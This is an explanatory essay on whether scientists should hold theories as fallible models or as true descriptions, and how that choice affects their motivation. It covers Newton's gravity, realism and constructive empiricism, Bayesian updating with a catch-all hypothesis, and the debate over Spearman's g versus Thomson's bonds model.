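# Whether scientists should hold their theories as fallible models or as descriptions of reality, and how the choice affects their motivation

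## What a theory claims and what a scientist can believe about it

Most scientific theories predict what people will observe and explain it by describing things nobody can see, such as forces and electrons. Philosophers of science disagree about how seriously to take those descriptions. Scientific realism is the view that our best theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things we cannot observe. Instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for predicting and controlling phenomena and need not describe a hidden reality. Fallibilism, which is compatible with either, is the view that any theory, however well supported, may turn out false and should stay open to revision.

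The dispute is as old as modern science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Robert Bellarmine treated Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy as a useful instrument for getting the planets' observed positions right, while Galileo held that the planets really do orbit the sun. Most of the argument since then has concerned evidence and logic, but the choice may also have practical effects. A scientist who regards a theory as provisional might work on it less hard, judge it more fairly, or both. Answering that question requires some distinctions, which Newton's theory of gravity can illustrate because it is familiar and turned out, strictly speaking, to be wrong.

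### Predictions, an equation and a force

Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687. It predicts where Jupiter will be next March, how high the tide will rise and when a comet will return. The predictions come from an equation, written in modern form as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the attraction between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the attraction to a quarter. The theory also includes the force itself, which pulls the earth towards the sun across 150 million kilometres of apparently empty space. Astronomers observe the earth's motion, but nobody observes the force. Philosophers use the word ontology for the things and processes that exist according to a theory, and the force is part of the ontology of Newton's theory.

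Newton kept what his theory claimed separate from what he believed about it. In the "General Scholium" from the *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, an essay he added to the second edition in 1713, he said it was enough that "gravity does really exist" and follows the laws he had set out. He had not been able to discover its cause from the phenomena, and he wrote that "I frame no hypothesis". He was blunter privately, in the *Original letter from Isaac Newton to Richard Bentley*, which he sent to the theologian in February 1693. There he described the idea of one body acting on another through a vacuum, with nothing to carry the action, as "so great an absurdity". He wrote that some agent must cause gravity, but left it to his readers to consider whether that agent was material or immaterial.

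Historians still disagree about what Newton believed, even though that statement looks clear. *Gravity and De gravitatione*, a study of how his ideas about gravity developed, argues that he did believe in action at a distance and that scholars have let the letter to Bentley override everything else he wrote. The dispute is a reason for caution in using famous scientists as evidence about belief, because Newton's convictions are much harder to establish than his calculations, which anyone can check.

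Suppose two astronomers in 1750 disagree about gravity. One thinks the sun pulls the earth directly, with nothing in between. The other thinks an undetected agent transmits the pull according to exactly the same law. They disagree only about what exists, so they will compute identical orbits, and no observation of a planet will settle the question.

### What realists and their opponents disagree about

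The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments. Applied to gravity, the first is that the solar system exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. The second is that the sentence "the sun attracts the earth" is literally true or false. The third is that science can give us knowledge of such matters, so we have good grounds for thinking our best theories are at least close to the truth.

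Traditional instrumentalists rejected the literal reading of theories. They held that a term for an unobservable thing has no meaning by itself, so talk of the sun's pull is a tool for calculating orbits and is neither true nor false. Some tried to translate such terms into talk about observations, so that "electron" might mean a white streak in a cloud chamber. These translations ran into severe difficulties, and few philosophers defend them now. The word "instrumentalism" is still used more loosely for views that require a theory only to work.

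The leading modern alternative to realism is constructive empiricism, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Van Fraassen reads theories literally, as realists do, but holds that science aims only at empirical adequacy. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, even if it is wrong about what is unobservable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* defines this more exactly. To present a theory is to specify a family of structures, called its models, and to mark certain parts of them as candidates for representing observable phenomena. The theory is empirically adequate if the phenomena match those parts of at least one model. For example, a model of Newton's theory contains masses, forces and moving bodies. For the theory to be empirically adequate, the motions must match those of bodies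 in the sky, but the forces need not correspond to anything real.

This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because "everything observable" includes what nobody has yet observed or ever will. Newton's theory fails it. Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds more per century than Newtonian calculations predict (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury is visible to the naked eye, so the theory is wrong about something observable, regardless of whether it is right about forces.

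Constructive empiricism is a doctrine about what counts as success in science, and it leaves individual scientists free to believe what they like. Van Fraassen uses "scientific gnostic" for someone who believes that the theories they accept are true, and "scientific agnostic" for someone who believes only that those theories are empirically adequate. In his view, the gnostic believes more than science requires but makes no error of reasoning. He also separates the aim of science from the aims of scientists, which may include fame. Constructive empiricism therefore implies nothing about what motivates scientists.

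### Confidence, interpretation and attachment

A "believer" in Newtonian gravity could be someone who is confident in the theory, who thinks the force is real, or who badly wants the theory to be true. People arguing about the proper attitude to theories often shift between these meanings.

Confidence is a matter of degree. Believing a claim means taking it to be true, which normally requires thinking it more likely true than false. Fallibilism does not prescribe a level of confidence, so a fallibilist can hold a theory with high confidence. Newton, in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, laid down the rule that scientists should regard propositions drawn from phenomena by induction as "accurately or very nearly true" until other phenomena make them more exact or reveal exceptions. This rule combines high confidence with openness to correction. The philosopher Alan Musgrave,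 in *The 'Miracle Argument' For Scientific Realism*, similarly argues that it is reasonable to believe the best available explanation tentatively, even though it might be false. If it proves false, the belief was wrong, but the person was not unreasonable to have held it. Newton's own theory illustrates this distinction. By 1887, according to the historian and philosopher of science George E. Smith in *Closing the Loop*, no scientific theory had undergone more extensive or more stringent testing. Three decades later general relativity was replacing it, so an astronomer who felt nearly certain of Newton's law in 1887 was mistaken but had excellent reasons for that confidence.

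A scientist's confidence in a theory doesn't determine what they take it to describe. Realists are generally fallibilists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Karl Popper, who made openness to refutation the mark of a scientific theory, was both. He thought that theories are attempts to describe the real world and that nobody can ever establish that one has succeeded. His realism was mainly about the aim of science. Most realists go further and think science has already found a good deal of truth, but they too accept that some of our best theories could be seriously mistaken.

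Instrumentalism does not guarantee an open mind either. A court astronomer might regard Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that reproduced the planets' motions around a stationary earth, as only a computing device and still refuse to consider any other way of computing. People can also interpret rival theories differently. Musgrave quotes a passage in which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a sixteenth-century man who is a realist about Copernicus's system and an instrumentalist about Ptolemy's.

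There is one logical limit on these combinations. A true theory must be empirically adequate, while an empirically adequate theory need not be true. For any theory T, then, the probability that T is true can be no higher than the probability that T is empirically adequate:

P(T is true) ≤ P(T is empirically adequate)

A consistent person cannot be more confident in the whole of Newton's theory, including its claims about force, than in its observable consequences. The realist, who believes the theory is true, takes a larger risk of error than the constructive empiricist, who believes only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen concedes that the constructive empiricist also risks error, because the measurements "will never all be in".

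Attachment to a theory is an emotional stake in its being true, and neither confidence nor interpretation determines it. Two astronomers in 1890 might both put the chance that Newton's law is exact at 95 percent, and both think the force is real. Yet one, who has given thirty years and a reputation to the law, might dread each new measurement of Mercury, while the other would be delighted by an exception. A scientist can also hope a claim is true while thinking it probably false. An instrumentalist's nearest equivalent to attachment would be a stake in the theory continuing to work as a tool.

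### Using a theory without believing it

To accept a claim is to decide to use it as a premise in one's work, whether or not one believes it. McKaughan and Elliott, in *Cognitive attitudes and values in science* (2015), follow the philosopher Jonathan Cohen in distinguishing acceptance from belief by how much control people have over each. People mostly find themselves with their beliefs, whereas acceptance is a policy they can choose. Engineers who plot a spacecraft's course with Newton's equation accept it for that purpose, though they know it is not exactly true. Someone can also believe a claim without accepting it. In an example McKaughan and Elliott borrow from Keith Frankish, a person believes that the gun in the desk drawer is unloaded, but might reasonably refuse to rely on that belief if offered a small sum to aim the gun at a loved one and pull the trigger.

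For van Fraassen, accepting a theory involves both believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to keep using its framework to confront new phenomena.

Scientists can pursue a theory, meaning work on it because it is worth developing, before anyone has confirmed it. A physicist might sensibly spend a year on an idea with a one in twenty chance of being right, if success would matter enough or the test is cheap. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) discusses the philosopher Mark Kaplan's view that even choosing which theory to build further research on is a practical decision, like deciding to teach a theory or calculate with it.

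Working researchers seem to find the separation natural. In *Scientific Realism in the Wild*, Beebe and Dellsén surveyed 1,798 people in seven sciences and in the history and philosophy of science. In every discipline, the average respondent agreed both that the most successful and rigorously tested theories are at least approximately true and that scientists can go about their daily business without believing that any theory they rely on is a literally correct description of the world. Respondents could be wrong about what the work requires, but their answers show that believing a theory is different from thinking scientists need to believe it.

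### What a scientist can care about

A scientist may be motivated by a question, such as why the planets move as they do, or by a line of work, including its calculations, its instruments, a skill that took years to acquire, and the company of others who have it. A scientist may also care that one particular answer is true, for instance that the inverse-square law is exact, and only this third motive is attachment.

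How the replacement of a theory affects a scientist depends on what the scientist cares about, as the case of Newton's theory shows. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general relativity accounted for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit by describing gravity as the curvature of spacetime instead of a force acting at a distance. An astronomer who had spent a career on Mercury to find the explanation would have been delighted. One who cared about the craft of computing orbits would have seen little change, because Newton's equation remains an excellent approximation wherever gravity is fairly weak and the required accuracy is not extreme. But one who needed Newton's law to be exactly right would have lost what mattered to them. For decades before 1915, an observer could not have told which of these motives an astronomer had from the hours they worked or the tables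 they produced.

Evidence that scientists are motivated by one thing is therefore not evidence that they are motivated by another. Scientists who report in a survey that they love their field may be interested in its questions or enjoy its daily work, so their answers do not show whether any of them needs a favoured theory to be true. Persistence, meaning continuing to develop and defend a theory despite contrary evidence, is just as ambiguous. It can come from attachment to the theory, from a sober judgement that the theory could still produce results, or from having skills that are of no use elsewhere. Similarly, if researchers defend their own published theories for too long, it does not follow that curiosity about a question distorts anyone's judgement. The most informative cases are those in which a theory fails but the question and the work remain, because the different motives should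 then lead to different behaviour.

Separating these terms makes it possible to test two common claims. The first is that fallibilism weakens the drive to do research, so that people who admit their theory may be false will work on it less hard or abandon it sooner. This is true only if conviction about an answer supplies much of a scientist's motivation and interest in the question or the work cannot make up for its loss. It would also have to be true of people like Newton, who admitted in the *Principia* that he might be wrong but remained very confident. The second claim is that attachment damages judgement, so that scientists who want a theory to be true weigh the evidence about it less accurately than scientists who do not mind either way. Testing this claim requires evidence about how well people judge, not about how many hours they work or how long their careers last. Neither claim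 implies the other, and if both are true, scientists face a trade-off between working hard on a theory and assessing it well.

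## The case for treating every theory as open to revision

The effect of fallibilism on scientists' motivation matters little unless they have good reason to be fallibilists. One reason is the logic of testing, and another is the record of confident scientists who turned out to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about how much either reason proves, and a few go further and conclude that scientists should not believe their theories at all.

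### Peirce and Popper

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who gave fallibilism its name, spent years measuring gravity with pendulums for the United States Coast Survey. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution* he borrowed a joke from the humorist George Derby, who suspected that when the sun stood still for Joshua it "might have wiggled a very little" while Joshua was looking elsewhere. Peirce argued that particles might likewise depart from the laws of mechanics by less than we can perceive, and that nobody has a right to deny this, because denying it would mean claiming absolutely exact knowledge.

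Under fallibilism, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes it, scientists can still assert that a theory has some probability of being true. For a few years Peirce wanted them to assert even less. In a lecture in February 1898 he said that belief "has no place in science at all". He defined full belief as a willingness to act on a proposition in "vital crises", and he thought pure science had nothing to do with action. In his view, scientists only add a proposition to the list of premises they propose to use, accepting it without believing it. They call a proposition an established truth when testing it further would, for now, be a waste of effort. If someone refutes it tomorrow, the true scientist "will be glad to have got rid of an error".

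Christopher Hookway, in *Belief, Confidence, and the Method of Science*, traces this position partly to a worry about having a stake in the answer. He imagines a microbiologist who invests his life savings in a business based on his own discovery. A refutation would dismay him, so he may not test the discovery properly. On this reading, Peirce mainly objected to attachment, and he attacked belief because he thought that acting on a belief creates attachment. Hookway considers giving up belief an excessive remedy, because the microbiologist's colleagues have not invested in the business and can still test the discovery.

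The lecture is also hard to reconcile with Peirce's earlier work. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), inquiry starts when a surprise turns a settled belief into doubt, and its goal is a new settled belief. Science can hardly be the best method of settling beliefs if it should never produce any. Soon after 1903, Peirce was again writing about "scientific belief".

Hookway's other difficulty concerns motivation. Someone who wants relief from doubt has little reason to adopt a method that may not deliver an answer for generations. Hookway finds it hard to see what could sustain such a person without the belief that current theories will probably prove approximately correct. Yet he ends by saying that scientists need to believe that the scientific life is possible and can be rewarding, and that their own contributions have value. A researcher could be sure of all this while doubting every theory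 in the field. Hookway also reasons about what motivation would require without offering evidence about what drives actual scientists.

Karl Popper, the twentieth century's best-known fallibilist, started from a logical asymmetry between failed and successful predictions. If a theory implies that a planet will be at a certain place tonight and the planet is elsewhere, something in the theory or in the assumptions behind the prediction is false. If the planet is there, the theory may still be false, because a false theory can make true predictions. Popper concluded that scientists should propose bold conjectures, try hard to refute them and still treat the survivors as conjectures, although he also thought some dogmatism could be useful.

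Popper held, as Peirce had in 1898, that scientists should not believe scientific propositions. Musgrave defends Popper's general approach but argues for tentative belief, on the principle that a reason for believing a theory need not prove it or even make it probable. So people who agree that every theory is open to revision can still disagree about whether to believe any of them.

Scientists cannot doubt everything at once. To use a planet's position as evidence against a theory, astronomers have to accept the report of the observation and the theory of how the telescope works. Treating every theory as open to revision therefore means relying on most theories at any given time but permanently exempting none from doubt.

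### The record of overturned theories

Logic shows only that a theory could be false. Two historical arguments are meant to show that our best theories probably are.

The older argument is the pessimistic induction, which many philosophers associate with a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, divides it into two steps. The premise is that scientists once believed many theories that they later judged false. The inference is that current theories will probably be judged false too. Scientists' confidence in a theory seems to be a poor guide to whether it will last. The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, quotes the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1903, two years before Einstein published special relativity, that the chance of new discoveries supplanting the fundamental laws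 of physics was "exceedingly remote".

An induction like this is only as strong as the resemblance between past and present science, and a realist can reply that today's theories have passed far more tests. The philosopher Kyle Stanford therefore focused on the scientists who think of theories rather than on the theories themselves. He considers the "problem of unconceived alternatives" the most serious challenge to scientific realism. Scientists often reach a theory by eliminating its rivals, which is reliable only if they have considered all the serious ones. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors adopted, and that the evidence of the time supported at least as well as the theory they accepted. Today's scientists are no better at imagining what they have missed, so they have probably overlooked serious rivals too, at least to fundamental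 theories about remote parts of nature.

Stanford's main cases come from nineteenth-century work on heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that the features of a parent's body directly cause the matching features in its offspring. He did not consider that what we now call genetic material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that whether a unit of heredity has any effect might depend on its relations to other units. August Weismann did not conceive that a specialised cell, such as a muscle cell, could contain a complete copy of the organism's hereditary information. None of them had considered these ideas and rejected them. Stanford chose biology because he expected such unconsidered alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics.

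Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, accepts that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives but denies that alternatives to current theories must therefore exist. He also objects to the sample. Stanford's cases are all theories that scientists later replaced, usually with something nobody had thought of when they adopted the old theory, so these cases will show unconceived alternatives however many or few our present theories have. Other critics add that the scientific community fairly quickly filled the gaps Darwin, Galton and Weismann left. Stanford answers that the space of possible theories seems to have no clear boundary, so filling gaps may never exhaust it. The historical cases do not establish that, but they do show that careful scientists can feel they have considered everything when they have not, which is enough to support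 fallibilism.

### Success and the parts of theories that survive

The main argument for realism is that it explains why science works so well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called realism "the only philosophy that does not make the success of science a miracle". If electrons do not exist, it seems an extraordinary coincidence that calculations about them keep giving correct results. Musgrave points out that one possible reply, that things merely behave as if there were electrons, restates this success without explaining it.

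Musgrave limits the argument because truth can explain only consistent success. It cannot explain why a refuted theory worked as well as it did. A false theory can succeed because some of its content resembles the content of a better one. For instance, Mars periodically appears to move backwards because the earth overtakes it. Ptolemy kept the earth still but gave Mars an epicycle that in effect reproduced the earth's yearly motion, so he predicted the backward loops correctly.

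Many realists generalise this idea and say that we should believe only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive. Chakravartty agrees with Stanford that scientists routinely fail to think of theories their successors will adopt, but replies that some claims persist anyway. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel described light as waves in an invisible medium, the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. J. J. Thomson and Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but both thought it had negative charge.

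Stanford objects that we can pick out the surviving parts only with hindsight. Chakravartty responds with a test that scientists can apply in advance. He thinks they should believe in a property if they know its causes and effects well enough to systematically manipulate things that have it. Negative charge easily passes this test. The test is less helpful in cosmology, where nobody can manipulate the early universe. Even where it works, scientists can use it to identify which parts of a theory to expect to last, but the theory as a whole remains open to revision.

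### The arithmetic of certainty

Some simple probability shows why it matters whether a scientist is certain of a theory or only very confident. Bayes's rule says how to revise a probability in the light of a new result. In terms of odds, it is:

new odds on the theory = old odds × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

Suppose three independent experiments each give a result that is ten times more likely if the theory is false than if it is true. Each result divides the odds that the theory is true by ten. If a scientist initially assigns the theory a probability of 0.99, the odds fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, then 0.99:1, then 0.099:1. If the initial probability is exactly 1, the results change nothing, because the chance that the theory is false starts at zero and stays at zero when multiplied by ten.

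| Probability that the theory is true | Begins at 1 | Begins at 0.99 | Begins at 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one result | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99999 |
| After two results | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9999 |
| After three results | 1 | 0.09 | 0.999 |

Even a thousand such results would not lower the certain scientist's confidence. The scientist in the last column can learn from experience but would need six of them before their confidence fell to 50%, so avoiding certainty does not by itself make anyone quick to learn.

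These sums treat "the theory is false" as a single possibility, but it covers many. Suppose the second scientist gives the remaining 0.01 to the only known rival. After the three results, that rival has a probability of 0.91 and looks close to established. Now suppose the scientist gives 0.005 to the rival and 0.005 to theories nobody has thought of, and that the results are equally likely under both. The original theory still falls to 0.09, but the rival and the unknown theories each reach only about 0.45. The evidence against the original theory is as strong as before, but the rival no longer looks close to established.

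Philosophers call this reserve the catch-all hypothesis. Ruhmkorff uses it in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) to make Stanford's argument precise. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best available one, the catch-all should get at least about as much probability as the best theory. Suppose the best theory has a probability of 0.4, a rival has 0.2 and the catch-all has 0.4. Eliminating the rival raises the best theory to 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or one half, and eliminating known rivals can never raise it further. Without a reserve, the same elimination would have raised it to 1, and no later evidence could have lowered it.

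The reserve is awkward to work with. "Something nobody has thought of" makes no definite prediction, so the probability of a result if the catch-all is true is guesswork, and the figures above assume a value for it. Bayes's rule also doesn't specify how to assign a probability to a newly proposed theory. The scientist can reassign all the probabilities from scratch or, if they kept a reserve, transfer some of it to the new theory.

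Ruhmkorff thinks the reserve could still shrink. If a theory stayed stable for a very long time while well-funded people tried hard to devise alternatives, and it also fit with theories in other fields, that would be evidence that no serious alternative exists. As an invented example, suppose that if alternatives exist, a century of searching has a one in two chance of missing them all. Someone who starts out thinking alternatives are as likely as not to exist should lower that probability to a third after one fruitless century, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. The evidence counts only if people really search, since a community that discouraged new theories would also find none. Stanford suspects that realism encourages such conservatism.

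Evidence of this kind takes more than a lifetime to build up. Popper compared scientists to masons adding to a cathedral, and Ruhmkorff uses the comparison to ask what masons should believe about a building they will not live to see finished.

### Whether scientists should believe theories at all

Keith Taber, a specialist in science education, writes in *Beliefs and Science Education* (2017) that teachers should present scientific ideas as things to doubt. *Things you should not believe in science* (2017) recommends adopting scientific knowledge for its usefulness, without treating it as an article of faith. Part of Taber's case is that school science simplifies. Pupils learn that pure water has a pH of 7, which is untrue at 0°C or 100°C, and those who took it as a fact have to unlearn it.

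Taber also argues that belief has held back research. Chemists used to call helium, neon and the related elements "inert gases", and he thinks their belief that these gases were inert probably long delayed the discovery that some of them form compounds. The geneticist Barbara McClintock proposed that genes can move around a chromosome when her colleagues were sure they could not, and she later won a Nobel Prize for the work. These examples give his argument some support, but it is hard to know how much sooner the discoveries would have come if everyone had been less sure.

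The conclusion also depends on Taber's unusually strong definition of beliefs as things people take to be "true and certain". In the ordinary sense of the word, a chemist who thought it 95 percent likely that xenon never reacts believed it, and still had a reason to try xenon with a powerful enough reagent. Taber's examples are therefore evidence against being certain of a theory, but not against believing it in the ordinary sense. Peirce's position was more radical, since he thought it as unscientific to call a conclusion probable as to call it certain. He held that the scientific method will eventually lead a community to the truth, but that there is no logical reason to suppose it has done so at any particular time. Taber does allow some beliefs, which he prefers to call "commitments". For example, scientists have to assume that there is a stable material world and that people can come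 to understand it.

Vickers objects that the evidence for some claims justifies believing them. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* he describes asking the audience at a 2023 conference of philosophers of science whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. More than 95 percent agreed, including many who do not consider themselves realists. Another of his examples is "smoking causes cancer". Researchers may revise their account of how it does so, but it is hard to imagine a scientific revolution that would lead people to deny that it does. Continental drift went from speculation to consensus, and then satellite measurements showed the continents moving.

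In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes that a claim will last if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 percent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because he excludes the obvious counterexample, nineteenth-century physics, on the grounds that its practitioners were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. If few earlier communities were diverse enough to qualify, most claims that pass the test have had only decades to be overturned.

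Vickers's examples are still convincing, largely because their wording leaves the details open. Someone can believe that smoking causes cancer without accepting any particular mechanism, whereas a fundamental theory of physics consists of such details. It is therefore possible to agree with Vickers about smoking and with Stanford about fundamental physics, and Vickers notes that Stanford himself believes facts like the one about smoking. Believing them doesn't require certainty. Someone who gives the smoking claim a probability of 0.999999 will act exactly as if they were certain, but could still notice if the evidence turned against it.

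### How confident to be and when to give up

Since fallibilism permits any probability short of 1, two fallibilists can have very different levels of confidence in the same theory. Ruhmkorff describes two ways of deciding how confident to be. An evidentialist never believes anything beyond the present evidence, so can't be confident of a fundamental theory without evidence that serious unconceived alternatives are unlikely. A voluntarist thinks the evidence permits a range of attitudes, from optimistic to pessimistic. Ruhmkorff tentatively favours voluntarism, partly because he suspects that some scientists would be less dedicated if they had to regard their theory as probably false. He presents this as plausible but unproven, and calls for empirical research on it.

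Fallibilism also doesn't settle when to give up a theory, because a failed prediction does not show where the mistake is. A scientist can treat a theory as open to revision and still look for the mistake elsewhere. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and looked for an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had guided that search, later proposed another unseen planet to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and this time the mistake was in Newton's theory.

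A theory can be worth pursuing even when it is unlikely to be true. The scientist whose confidence has fallen to 0.09 might reasonably keep working on it for years, especially if most colleagues are already working on its rivals.

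## Why accurate predictions do not settle what exists

Realists argue that a theory's success is evidence that the things it describes exist. This argument is weaker if quite different objects would produce the same observations, because scientists then cannot determine from correct predictions which objects exist. Forgetting this leads scientists to treat part of a model as a real thing without evidence beyond the model's success, which is called reification.

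### How a summary turns into a cause

Reification tends to happen in stages. Researchers introduce a quantity because it summarizes their data or makes a calculation easier. It predicts well, so they keep it and give it a name. Later, someone uses the named thing to explain the same data it summarized.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi took ten attributes of various car models and calculated the weighted sum that best captured the differences between them. Price, weight, engine size and horsepower go up with this sum and fuel economy goes down, so it roughly measures how big a car is. Nobody would say that the sum causes a car to have a large engine, because engine size was used to calculate it. It is easier to mistake such a sum for a cause when the measurements concern something hidden, such as a mind.

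In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called the error of mistaking the abstract for the concrete the "Fallacy of Misplaced Concreteness". His chief example was the assumption, which physicists had made since the seventeenth century, that one can say where a piece of matter is at an instant without mentioning any other place or time. Whitehead praised the "astounding efficiency" of this scheme for organising research but called it "quite unbelievable" as a picture of the universe. He saw no conflict between the two judgements, because an abstraction can work well for the questions it was made for and still leave out most of what exists.

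The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, called a closely related error the "mind projection fallacy", comparing it to a film projector, which makes marks on a strip of film look like objects moving across a screen. He was mainly worried about people who mistake probabilities for physical influences, and he liked to illustrate the point with an urn. Suppose it holds two red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two without replacement. If the first is red, the chance that the second is red drops from a half to a third. The removal of a red ball could explain that drop physically, but it cannot explain why the chance that the first was red also drops to a third if you see only the second ball and it is red. A later draw cannot influence an earlier one, so the probability must describe what the observer knows about the urn.

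Jaynes did not object to imagining hidden causes. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990) he called finding the right hypothesis "the highest form of creativity", as long as the scientist treats it as tentative and tests it. He also described a second form of the fallacy, in which people assert that there is no cause because they don't know of one.

Physicists argued about how far to take such warnings after Mermin (2009), in *What's bad about this habit*, accused them of taking "their most successful abstractions to be real properties of our world". His examples included quantum states, electromagnetic fields and spacetime. Alford (2009), in *Mermin habitually answers opinions, real and abstract*, asked why Mermin accepted atomic spectra and the tracks of particles in a spark chamber as real but not magnetic fields. Nauenberg, in another letter, complained that Mermin had not defined "real"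 and proposed that it should mean whatever a device can record. Derek Walton admitted in Physics Today (2009) that he was not sure what a real property is. The exchange exposed a gap in the charge of reification, because accusing someone of wrongly treating an abstraction as a thing requires a standard for when it would be right to do so.

### General intelligence: one factor or a thousand elements

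People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, attributed this to a single general factor, which psychologists call g. The mathematics of his proposal is simple enough to show exactly what a good fit to the data does not settle.

Suppose that scores on two tests, A and B, have a correlation of 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step. In Spearman's model each score is a multiple of g plus a part peculiar to that test:

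score on A = 0.707 × g + a part specific to A

score on B = 0.566 × g + a part specific to B

The multipliers are called loadings. If all the scores are on a standard scale, a test's loading is its correlation with g. The specific parts are unrelated to each other, so g is the only link between the tests, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, 0.707 × 0.566 = 0.4.

Now suppose that g does not exist. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson imagined instead that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he came to call bonds, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Say there are 1,000, all independent and equally important. Test A draws on 50 percent of them and test B on 32 percent, so A uses 500 and B uses 320. Because the selections are random, about half of B's elements will also be among A's, which makes 160 in common. The correlation is the number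 of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

160 ÷ √(500 × 320) = 160 ÷ 400 = 0.4

If the tests draw on proportions p₁ and p₂ of the elements, the expected correlation is √(p₁ × p₂), regardless of the number of elements. With proportions of 0.50 and 0.32, it is √(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.4. The square roots of these proportions, 0.707 and 0.566, equal Spearman's loadings.

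Matching a single number is easy, and Spearman's evidence was a pattern across many tests. Adding test C, which draws on 18 percent of the elements, and test D, which draws on 8 percent, gives these correlations:

| | A (50%) | B (32%) | C (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (32%) | 0.40 | | |
| C (18%) | 0.30 | 0.24 | |
| D (8%) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Spearman would check for a general factor by splitting the four tests into two pairs and multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other. If one factor lies behind all the scores, every split gives the same product. Here, pairing A with B and C with D gives 0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, and the other two splits also give 0.048, so the data pass the check even though no general factor produced them.

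Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, threw dice to imitate test scores. He said that Spearman's cases were "by no means 'crucial'", because they were equally consistent with the presence or absence of a general factor. He did not conclude that Spearman was wrong.

If Thomson were right, a psychologist who estimates g would be estimating the sum of all 1,000 elements. Test A's correlation with that sum is 500 ÷ √(500 × 1,000), or 0.707, which equals A's loading on g. Thomson later wrote, in a passage that Gavan Tredoux quotes, that the dispute would disappear if factors had no more reality than "an average, or an index of the cost of living". A cost-of-living index is useful and can change people's lives, but it doesn't cause the prices it summarizes.

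Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model with 1,000 people, each with 2,766 independent abilities. Each of eleven tests drew on some abilities from a shared pool of 500 and some that no other test used. In a standard analysis, a single factor described 48 percent of the variation in scores, and the data comfortably passed a statistical test for whether one factor was enough. The 48 percent was on the high side, since the average over a thousand new runs was 29 percent. Shalizi also showed that the factor would look heritable if the separate abilities were heritable, so evidence that g runs in families would not show that g is real.

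The simulation does not show that g is unreal. Shalizi compares his argument to pointing out that a watch has stopped. The time it shows may be right, but the watch is no evidence of it. Real intelligence tests fail the check for a single factor, which refutes Spearman's original theory and is equally a problem for the simplest form of Thomson's model, because that model easily passes the check. Both sides have since made their models more complicated. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) concluded that the two models cannot be told apart statistically. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found that they nevertheless give "radically different interpretations of how the brain works".

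A third possibility is that abilities help one another to develop, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason from written problems. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that networks of interacting variables generally produce data that fit a model with a hidden common factor, even though nothing in the network corresponds to that factor.

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that the charge of reification also applies to Thomson. Nobody has observed a bond either. Thomson assumed that every bond could contribute to any test, and Tredoux argues that this makes each bond a small piece of general ability, so the model still assumes g. He adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among hundreds of independent elements and combine the results. These are fair objections to believing in bonds, but they do not restore the inference from correlations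 to g, because Thomson's argument depends only on bonds being possible.

Still, g has considerable predictive power. On 1 June 1932 Scotland tested 87,498 eleven-year-olds, about 95 percent of the schoolchildren born in 1921. Ian Deary's *An intelligent Scotland* reports that when some of them took the same test again at around 80, their scores correlated 0.66 with their childhood scores. Across all the studies of the question, a 15-point advantage in childhood went with about a 25 percent lower risk of dying in middle to old age. Thomson, who devised the Scottish test, doubted that it measured a single thing, and its predictions would be just as good if it measured the sum of many.

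Psychologists often overlook this. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* contrasts the usual view that g causes test performance with the view that g results from it. According to *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures*, researchers regularly conflate the g derived from statistics with the g that is supposed to exist in the mind.

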